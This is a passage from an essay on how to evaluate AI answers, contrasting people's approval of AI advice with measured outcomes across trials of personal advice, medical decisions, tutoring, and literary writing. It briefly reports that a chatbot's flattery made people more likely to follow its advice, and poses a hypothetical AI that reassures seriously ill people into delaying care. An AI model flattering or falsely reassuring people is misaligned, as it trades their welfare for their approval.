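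Another group of onlookers could help explain the half-point difference. Before seeing any replies, recipients would write down background they had left out of the description, such as what they had already tried. Only this group of onlookers would read it. If the AI's lead in this group fell to 0.4, missing information would account for 0.4 of the difference. The remaining 0.1 would come from being the person with the problem, for example from wanting a particular answer.

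To test more directly whether recipients' wish to have their side taken affects their ratings, researchers could include conflicts in which independent readers had heard both sides and agreed on who was at fault. Recipients and onlookers would each rate a reply that took the recipient's side and one that didn't. If recipients who had been at fault preferred the supportive reply and onlookers didn't, the likely reason would be the recipients' stake in the answer.

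## Whether people who act on the answers fare better

People can like an answer, follow it and still end up worse off, so the most demanding test measures what happens to them afterward. Researchers randomly assign people with a real question to receive an answer from either an AI or a human expert. The recipients rate the answer right away, before the outcome is known. Weeks or months later, someone who doesn't know which answer each person received records the outcome, such as whether an infection cleared or a student passed.

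Random assignment makes the group given AI answers and the group given human answers alike on average in everything except the source of the answer, so a difference in outcomes must come from the answers or from chance. It also helps to have a third group that gets no answer, because if the first two do equally well, comparing them with the third shows whether both kinds of answer helped or neither did.

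By measuring both approval and outcomes, researchers can check whether the source with higher approval also produces better outcomes. This differs from checking whether people who approve of their answer do better than people who don't.

### Approval as a surrogate measure

Medical researchers know this problem well because they often judge treatments by surrogate measures such as blood pressure or tumor size. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die, so doctors assumed the drugs saved lives.

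The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also had a dangerous effect on the heart that counting irregular beats did not detect.

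The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew the general lesson in a 1996 review: "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Ross Prentice, another statistician, had proposed a stricter test in 1989. Once a doctor knows the value of the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the predicted outcome. For approval and advice, the condition is:

P(recovery | approval, source) = P(recovery | approval)

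Here is an invented example in which approval fails this test.

| | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve of their answer | 50% | 80% |
| Recovery among those who approve | 80% | 68% |
| Recovery among the rest | 60% | 45% |
| Recovery overall | 70% | 63.4% |

In both groups, people who approve of their answer are more likely to recover than those who don't, by 20 percentage points with human answers and 23 with AI answers. Yet the AI's answers raise approval to 80% and lower recovery to 63.4% (0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 45%). A researcher who had only the human group's figures might expect 80% approval to produce a recovery rate of 76% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%).

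This could happen if the human experts tell people to see a doctor and the AI reassures them they can wait. People with mild illnesses may be more willing to accept any answer, and they recover either way, so approval predicts recovery for both the experts' answers and the AI's. But the AI's reassurance also appeals to some people with serious illnesses, who then wait too long.

The overall recovery rates are the fair comparison because they include everyone assigned to each source. The rates among those who approve (80% and 68%) can't alone show that the AI's advice is worse, because more people approve of the AI's answers and the additional people may have been sicker from the start.

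One trial also can't establish that approval is a safe substitute for outcomes. Medical researchers compare many trials to see whether the treatments with the largest effects on a surrogate measure also have the largest effects on the outcome. The equivalent for AI would be to test many systems and see whether the ones people like most also help them most.

### Why few trials measure outcomes

Trials that measure outcomes need far more people than blinded comparisons do. About 30 independent comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 75%, where chance would give 50%. ("Detect" here means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.) Telling a 75% recovery rate from a 70% one with the same reliability takes about 1,250 people in each group. The number per group is approximately:

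n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Distinguishing a recovery rate of 72.5% from one of 70% takes more than 5,000 people per group.

A rater can compare two answers to the same question, but a patient can act on only one, and many patients would have had the same outcome whichever answer they received. Some patients also ignore the advice. If an answer raises the recovery rate by five percentage points among those who follow it, and only half do, the difference between the groups given different answers shrinks to two and a half points.

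Outcome trials are also slower, and researchers have to protect participants from dangerous advice, which can make the AI they test different from the one people use. For these reasons, most existing trials lack part of the full design. Some compare AI with ordinary resources instead of a human expert, and many don't compare approval between the groups.

### Personal advice and later well-being

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) measured both approval and a later outcome. The trial, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, included 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation right away, and about 95% of them answered further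 questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group. At the follow-up there was no clear difference, with a gap of −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a scale that combined ten questionnaires.

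Approval was also similar in the two groups. At the follow-up, they were about equally likely to say that the advice they followed had made them feel better. Personal advice therefore did no better than a chat about hobbies on either measure, whereas a strong version of the appeal view might predict that people would love the advice and get nothing from it.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 in the advice group and 0.17 in the hobby group. But following the advice may not have caused the difference. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

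The trial can't rule out a benefit either. Discussing a personal problem raised the share of people who followed advice by about 16 percentage points. If following it really improved well-being by 0.11, the advice group as a whole would gain only about 0.02, which is well within the margin of error. Detecting a gain that small would require a much larger trial.

People rated the advice right after the conversation. Those who said they intended to follow it were more likely to do so, as were those who found it surprising. Ratings of its value, safety and concreteness did not clearly predict whether people followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them.

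More than 60% of people followed even the highest-stakes advice. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that was poorly justified.

The trial compared one chatbot conversation with another, so it would show no benefit if talking to the chatbot about anything helped people equally. It did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser or with no conversation. Each participant had only one conversation, and a filter replaced the 0.09% of messages that were potentially harmful before anyone saw them. The filter made little difference to most people, but ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have it.

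### Business advice in Kenya

Profit matters to small business owners and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4 business assistant or a standard business guide. The assistant was therefore compared with general written guidance, not with a human consultant.

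The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gain is less certain than the difference between the two groups.

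The main results do not include ratings of the advice, but the entrepreneurs chose which suggestions to act on, which is a more serious form of approval than a rating. Their choices seem to explain the uneven effect. Otis and colleagues found that weaker entrepreneurs chose to carry out different suggestions than stronger ones, but found no sign that they asked different questions or got different advice.

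This is a problem for any method that gives each answer a single score. An expert would probably have rated the assistant's advice to both groups about equally, yet it seems to have helped one group and hurt the other. A list of ten reasonable ideas may be very useful to someone who can tell which two suit their shop, but harmful otherwise. Raters in blinded comparisons tend to reward such lists for being thorough.

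### Medical decisions and patient outcomes

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling a family doctor or going to urgent care. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source, such as an internet search.

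Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people using a chatbot identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and the right course of action in less than 44%, no better than the control group. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%.

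Some participants had left out important details when they described the symptoms, and some had missed or rejected a correct suggestion. An ordinary blinded comparison would not detect either problem, because it gives raters a complete question and a finished answer. The Reddit study, for example, gave ChatGPT the full text of each patient's post. A chatbot could win such a comparison and still be of little use to a person who doesn't know which symptoms to mention.

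The trial's main results measure people's decisions rather than how much they liked the chatbots. It compared the chatbots with ordinary sources, not with a doctor, and did not measure health outcomes. The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it. The models tested are now much weaker than the best available, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions.

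#### AI help for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI tool in visits with real patients. The tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't.

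Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In a survey, all the clinicians who had used it said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But when patients later reported whether they felt better, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups.

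The evidence of benefit weakens as the measure gets closer to the patient's health. The clinicians could still be right, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so preventing some errors might change the recovery rate by less than a percentage point. Errors, like approval, are a surrogate measure, but they are a better one because a physician has to find something specific that the clinician did wrong.

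The study compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it. It therefore provides evidence about AI as a second opinion, but little evidence about whether patients would do better with an AI's answer than with a physician's.

### Tutoring compared with usual teaching

Education researchers can measure outcomes more easily than medical researchers, because every student takes tests and most have room to improve. Four trials from 2026 added AI to ordinary teaching. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* describes eight weeks of teacher-led mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, for two school years. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues let instructors design AI tools for their own courses. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated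 AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a tutor built into university courses. Li and colleagues describe that tutor's estimated effect on learning as negative. The table covers the other three trials.

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Effect on test scores (standard deviations) | Evidence on approval or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Usual lessons | +0.26 | Teachers' comments in focus groups |
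| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial mathematics students in 18 middle schools | Usual remedial lessons, some with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | Records of how often students used the tutor |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | The usual course | +0.26 | Course evaluations, activity records and a survey |

An effect of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In each of these three trials, the AI was either added to a course that a teacher was already giving or replaced part of it. None of the trials compared AI with a human tutor.

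The Sierra Leone result is also less certain than you would expect from the number of students, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The researchers assigned whole classrooms, and students in the same classroom tend to get similar results because they share a teacher. Assigning the same students individually would have cut the margin of error by about half or more. The Gemini lessons also included tablets or computers, work in pairs and a set lesson plan, all of which might help without an AI. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

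In Tennessee, the gains were about as large as earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The median student didn't message Khanmigo on two thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, even though they could get an explanation with one click. A blinded comparison of Khanmigo's explanations with a teacher's would not have shown this low use, because raters have to read the explanations.

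Li and colleagues suggest that AI helped in their trial because instructors designed the tools for their own students, whereas Liu and colleagues tested a more uniform tool. The Sierra Leone trial fits this explanation, since teachers there planned their own Gemini lessons. But the trials also differed in subject, students and type of assessment, and Li and colleagues did not compare instructor-designed tools with standard ones.

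#### When approval and learning disagree

Of the studies in this group, the university trial by Li and colleagues compares approval with learning most clearly. They measured learning through supervised exams that students took without AI, and used each university's usual course evaluations to measure satisfaction. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). Satisfaction showed no clear change (−0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.10), so a university that judged the tools by its course evaluations would have seen no benefit.

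A survey of the students who had the tools would have led to the opposite conclusion. For every student who said the AI had made their educational experience worse, about 16 said it had improved it. Only 41% of the students in those courses responded, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what the AI changed. One approval measure covered the course as a whole and the other covered the AI tools, and neither would have been a good estimate of the effect on exam scores.

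The exam result has its own weakness, because the researchers excluded ten course terms without having planned to in advance. They had a good reason, since students might have been able to use AI during the assessments.

*Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor's account by rojasc, describes a smaller experiment with a different result for approval. Students with AI access rated the course and its instructor more favorably than students without it, but the two groups expected similar grades. Expected grades are students' guesses, so they are weak evidence of what the students learned.

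Students may not be able to tell when AI has stopped them from learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. They did not think they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm. Getting the answer feels like progress, so a student's rating at the end of a practice session could favor the version that teaches less.

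### AI tutors compared with human tutors

Two trials compared AI with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi studied 165 students at five British secondary schools. When a student's answer to a mathematics question revealed a misunderstanding, a text chat opened with either a human tutor or an AI model called LearnLM, whose messages an expert tutor checked one by one before sending. The researchers assigned sessions at random and presented every tutor as human, so being told that a tutor was an AI could not affect how students responded.

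Students in the AI sessions did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote everything themselves, and the supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's messages with little or no editing. But the tutors didn't judge human-written messages in the same way, and they could fix the AI's mistakes before students saw them. The result supports using AI with an expert checking it, but not AI by itself.

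In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors without a supervisor. They recruited 2,383 adults to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each participant took a practice test, then spent an hour in a text chat with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with a human expert, or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test with new questions. The experts had written GRE questions professionally or had taught for the test for at least five years.

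After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained 6.2 percentage points more than those without tutoring (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). People with human tutors gained 7.0 points more (3.9 to 10.2). Both gains amount to nearly two extra correct answers out of 27. If AI tutoring were merely appealing, there would be no reason to expect such a gain, so this is good evidence that it helps people learn, at least as measured by a test with right and wrong answers.

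Northcutt and colleagues estimated the difference between AI and human tutoring at −0.58 points (90% confidence interval −2.18 to 1.03). They had decided to treat any difference within about four points as equivalent, so the result met their standard. The evidence on human tutoring is weaker, because it comes from only 140 sessions taught by a small number of tutors. On the verbal test, people taught by human tutors scored about two points higher, and the researchers could not establish equivalence. They tested people immediately, so they don't know how much anyone remembered later.

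#### Did experts prefer the tutors that taught best?

*StudentBench* is also close to the test medical researchers use for surrogates, with AI tutors in place of treatments. In a separate study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that two AI systems had prepared for the same student. The tutors did not know which system had written which. For most pairs of systems, they preferred one by more than the margin of error.

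The experts tended to prefer plans by Anthropic's Opus models, but the learning results did not separate the systems in the same way. The researchers compared 12 AI tutors on both tests combined. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.755). One version of Opus 4.8 had the largest average gain, but the newer Opus 5 came tenth.

The experts' preferences may still have been useful, because the study could reliably detect a difference between two tutors only if it was nearly five points or more. Each tutor's average gain had a margin of error of more than two points, and the whole benefit of AI tutoring was only about six. The experts could separate most of the systems with 2,028 comparisons, but more than 2,000 tutoring sessions were too few to show whether they had ranked them correctly.

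A lesson plan is also only part of what a tutor does. On the mathematics test, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages. Students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. These are correlations, so faster replies may not have caused the extra learning, but an expert reading a lesson plan can't see how long a student waits for help. Northcutt and colleagues suspect this partly explains why some systems with unpopular plans taught as well as people did.

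The experts compared AI plans only with other AI plans, so the study can't show whether they would have preferred AI to human teaching. Researchers could test this with a modest addition to the study. Human tutors also planned their sessions around each student's mistakes, so researchers could have an AI plan a lesson for the same student and ask blinded experts to choose between the two plans. Students would rate their sessions before taking the second test. With enough human tutors, researchers could then see whether the plans experts chose and the sessions students liked were the ones that raised scores.

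## Taste and moral questions without an answer key

Nobody can look up whether a paragraph is well written or whether a man should move his ailing mother into a nursing home, but some study designs still work for such questions. Researchers can match answers for length, tone and subject without knowing which answer is best. Experts can adjudicate only part of an answer. They can check whether the advice about the nursing home gets the costs right, contradicts itself or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons, but advice that passes all these checks can still recommend the wrong thing.

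Researchers can also follow outcomes. A year after the man acts on the advice, they could record his mother's health, his income or whether he regrets the decision. Keeping her at home might turn out better on one measure and worse on another, and no amount of data would show which matters more. Researchers have to make that value judgment themselves, and they should state it before they see the results.

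### AI against trained writers

The most detailed evidence on taste comes from fiction and literary nonfiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. For each task, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of its style and a detailed summary of a real passage. They then wrote their own version of the passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit.

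GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Both sides told the same story at about the same length, so plot and length probably don't explain the readers' choices. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's books but leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

Readers saw unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by an AI. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The 28 writers were also the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

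Three experts judged each pair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the majority verdicts. On writing quality, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of 150 pairs when the AI had only a prompt. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI's in 62.2% of 90 pairs. A majority vote makes a two-to-one split look unanimous, so the margins are smaller when each vote counts separately:

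| Share of votes for the AI | Quality, prompted AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI | Style match, prompted AI | Style match, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

General readers thought the AI wrote better even before fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the experts' choices with those of an earlier group of 131 lay readers, who often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One lay reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the imagery and the choice of detail.

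The published odds ratios can make these preferences look stronger than they were. For style match after fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio is 8.16, but they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, which is odds of less than three to one. The published ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which equals the square of the ordinary odds when readers must pick one of the two.

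The experts agreed with one another far more than the law professors did. Their kappa on writing quality was 0.41 for prompted AI and 0.67 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. The experts' votes after fine-tuning were split fairly evenly between AI and human writing, so their agreement came from something in particular excerpts, not from a general liking for AI. It could still reflect a shared taste, because most of the experts had trained in similar programs. One writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's "homogenizing voice" was no different from the "homogenizing impulse" of American MFA programs.

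The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI is less certain than their earlier preference for human writing. The researchers paired one excerpt from each fine-tuned model with three human ones, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI excerpts. Even if all 90 pairs were independent, the 62.2% would have a margin of error of about ten points. The AI was also fine-tuned on the author's books, and GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward wording in its excerpts, while the writers had 20 samples from which to imitate the author's voice. The study therefore shows that fine-tuned AI can beat a talented writer's imitation of an author, but it doesn't compare the AI with the author.

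### Whether removing clichés changes style or quality

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the removal of clichés and other marks of AI style. Their first evidence comes from Pangram, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. When comparing prompted excerpts with human ones, experts were much less likely to choose a text with a high Pangram score, while general readers did not avoid such texts.

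The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. They measured cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude listed possible clichés, and the researchers kept those that two of them independently confirmed. One statistical model predicted Pangram's score from features such as cliché density, and another predicted the experts' choices from those features and the score. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high score and a low preference. Afterward, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not clearly different from zero.

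This is weaker support than it seems. Before fine-tuning, Pangram scored nearly every AI text near one and nearly every human text near zero, so the link between its scores and the experts' preferences is little more than the finding that they preferred human writing. Clichés explain about a sixth of that link, and all three features in the analysis together explain about a quarter. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only about one AI excerpt in 30, which left hardly any variation for clichés to explain. Fine-tuning also changed the vocabulary, voice and details at the same time. In a better test, editors would replace only the clichés in the prompted excerpts, and researchers would measure how much of the experts' preference for human writing disappeared.

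If clichés do matter, removing them may improve a text's quality as well as change its style. Researchers can try to separate what advice recommends from how it is worded, but the wording of fiction is much of what the reader came for. In one pair from the study, both versions described the effects of racism. One listed "police brutality, discrimination, violence," while the other mentioned a 13-year-old shot by a police officer. An expert preferred the second because it was specific. The detail is hard to dismiss as polish because it gives the reader something to picture.

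Some marks of AI style are recognized faults in human writing too. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said that experts had objected to over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness. Other marks may have nothing to do with quality. For example, some readers treat a dash as a sign of AI, and removing one improves a story only for those who think AI wrote it and dislike that.

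A phrase also becomes a cliché only through overuse, so people who have read more will notice more clichés. This may help explain why experts and general readers disagreed about the same prompted excerpts. Comparing texts in pairs can miss such repetition, because a reader who sees one AI story can't tell that many others resemble it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which AI stories repeated one another's plot elements, while human-written plots rarely recurred.

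Better prose may not fix the sameness of AI stories. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with those of five AI models on the same prompts and could still tell them apart by their narrative choices after editing for style. Human writers tended to make rarer choices. A rare choice isn't always a good one, but sameness across a body of stories is a fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not have detected it, because they gave the plot to both the human and AI writers.

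### Whether judges make a work good or recognize that it is

Experts' preferences can be evidence of quality only if there is something for them to be right about. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nobody really accepts that all tastes are equally right. He was replying to the argument that feelings of pleasure, unlike beliefs, refer to nothing beyond themselves and so can't be false. If beauty is a matter of feeling, it would follow that nobody's taste can be wrong. But Hume thought a person who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

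Hume's solution was that some people are better judges than others. They notice small details, have practice with the kind of work in question, can compare it with others, reason well and are free of prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is what such people agree on. He illustrated attention to detail with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

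The key was in the barrel whether or not anyone tasted the wine, which complicates the view that good judges make a work good. *Of the Standard of Taste* leaves room for both ideas, because good judges detect qualities that really are in the work, but those qualities count as beauties only because human minds are made to enjoy them. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* likewise finds two standards in the essay, the judges' joint verdict and the general rules of art. Hume based those rules on what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and compared stating them to finding the key.

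On a rival view, quality doesn't depend on anyone's response, so all the judges could miss it. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one very beautiful and one very ugly. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. If he is right, beauty has value even with no judge to enjoy it. Moral realists similarly hold that slavery was wrong even where every respected authority approved of it.

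The two views differ on whether AI could exceed human standards. On Hume's view, an AI could write better novels than any person has, but a novel that even the best human judges could never come to admire would not be good. On Moore's view, such a novel could still be good. Similarly, under moral realism, an AI could be right about a moral question that every human judge would continue to get wrong.

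Blinded comparisons would be very hard to interpret if an AI's moral judgment could surpass that of its judges. If a new model's moral advice won fewer comparisons than the old model's, its judgment might have become worse or might have become better than the judges', and the win rate would be the same either way. It would be reckless to assume that the AI knew better without other evidence, such as a record of giving advice that experts rejected at first and accepted after looking into it.

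People who think good judges define quality and people who think they detect it would use much the same tests in practice. Hume's judges are an ideal, and the 28 writers in one study may fall well short of it, so on either view it makes sense to ask what people would prefer with more time, knowledge and care.

### Whether a preference lasts

Hume warned of the "flutter or hurry of thought" in a first reading and believed judges should read an important work more than once. He also trusted admiration that lasted, as Homer's had for two thousand years. Researchers can't wait that long, but they can ask readers to choose again after a few weeks.

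The second choice should come after readers have heard the best criticism of both texts. Critics who don't know the sources would write the strongest case for each text at equal length. Some readers will change their minds for no particular reason, so the study also needs a group that rereads without the criticism. Suppose the AI wins 60 of 100 choices at first in both groups. (These numbers are invented.)

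| | Switch from AI to human | Switch from human to AI | Final choices for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread only | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56 of 100 |
| Reread with criticism | 24 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 44 of 100 |

Readers in the first group are equally likely to switch whether or not they initially chose the AI, but the AI still loses four choices because more readers initially chose it. The criticism accounts for the other 12 choices the AI loses in the second group.

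*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to a rereading test. The study used openings of about 8,000 words from recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Each of 15 avid readers read two openings, both in a published human translation and in an AI translation, without being told which was which. A system using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to translate, review and revise produced the AI versions. After reading both versions in full, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%). At least a day later, they compared the same translations in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%).

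Only the second result was statistically significant, but that was because there were many more judgments; the preference had hardly grown. The task had also changed, with readers now comparing short passages side by side and marking good and bad phrases. The study therefore suggests that readers still preferred human translation on a second look, but it can't isolate the effect of rereading. It also can't show whether a preference for AI would last, since these readers didn't start with one.

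Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers a few weeks after the fiction experiment. Each writer received 15 pairs of texts in which an evaluator had preferred the AI's, and in five of them the writer had been the evaluator. The writers saw the evaluator's reasons and could agree or disagree. This has most elements of a test by delay and criticism, but the researchers also revealed which texts were by AI. They report themes from the interviews, not how many verdicts changed. One writer worried that they had looked mainly for "readability" and chosen the easier text over the more original one. The test is meant to find such second thoughts, though learning that a machine wrote the text may have prompted this one.

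### Whether verdicts stay consistent

If a person's verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the two verdicts is unreliable. Researchers can check for such changes without knowing which verdict is right. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 ways. Then 556 people chose which version better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

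People chose the AI's version 55.3% of the time without author labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Who wrote a text doesn't affect whether it sounds Cockney, so the 13.7-point difference between correct and swapped labels means people judged inconsistently. Thirteen AI models did the same task and were even less consistent, with a difference of 34.3 points.

Labels don't always have this effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in how readers rated short stories labeled as human (4.72 on average), labeled as AI (4.52) or left unlabeled (4.37). With roughly 250 readers, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a label may matter more when people must choose between two similar texts.

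For moral questions, researchers can reword the case. They might describe the same policy as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die, or ask whether an act is acceptable instead of whether it is wrong. Raters who prefer the AI's answer to one version and the human's answer to the other don't have a settled preference between the two advisers.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested advice in the same way in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Most of the models they tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the question was turned around. People did not show this bias. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that an adviser can sound thoughtful in a single answer without having a stable position.

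Advice can pass such a test and still be bad. An adviser who always recommended obeying the law would be consistent but sometimes badly wrong. Researchers also have to agree on which changes are irrelevant, which can itself be a moral question. For example, philosophers disagree about whether there is an important difference between killing someone and letting them die.

Consistency tests need specific cases because people agree too easily on principles. Hume observed that everyone praises justice, partly because the word implies praise, and that people differ when they describe what a just person does. He concluded that the "merit of delivering true general precepts in ethics is indeed very small." An AI that advises honesty and compassion may therefore win approval from people who would disagree about what to do. In the comparison with the *New York Times* columnist, some of GPT-4's advice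 was this abstract. A study could guard against this problem by asking raters what the person would do if they followed each answer, before asking which answer is better.

### Whether better-informed judges move toward the answer

If a preference comes from inexperience, it should weaken as people learn more. The fiction experiment offers a rough test, because the experts knew more about writing than the general readers did. The experts were less favorable to both prompted and fine-tuned AI. On writing quality, general readers favored prompted AI, while experts disfavored it. Both groups favored fine-tuned AI, though the experts did so less strongly.

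This supports the appeal view for prompted AI, because much of what general readers liked was fluency, and people trained to look past it preferred the human texts. The results are also some evidence that fine-tuned AI had improved in ways that trained readers value. But the experts differed from the general readers in more than knowledge. They were young writers comparing their peers' work with a machine's, and their training may have taught them what is in fashion as well as how to judge writing. The models also date from 2024, so the result for prompted AI may not hold for current ones.

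A better test would vary knowledge among similar readers. Researchers could randomly assign general readers either to spend a few weeks reading and discussing an author's books or to read something unrelated. Both groups would then judge the same pairs. If the first group's choices were closer to the experts' than the second group's were, knowledge would explain part of the difference between experts and general readers.

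With moral advice, the information could include facts about the likely consequences, accounts by the people affected and the best arguments on each side. Researchers would need to choose this material without favoring either answer, because a one-sided case can also persuade people. To check for this, they could vary the order of the arguments and who writes them. If readers moved toward the AI's advice only when an AI had written the arguments for it, the cause would probably be persuasive writing rather than better information.
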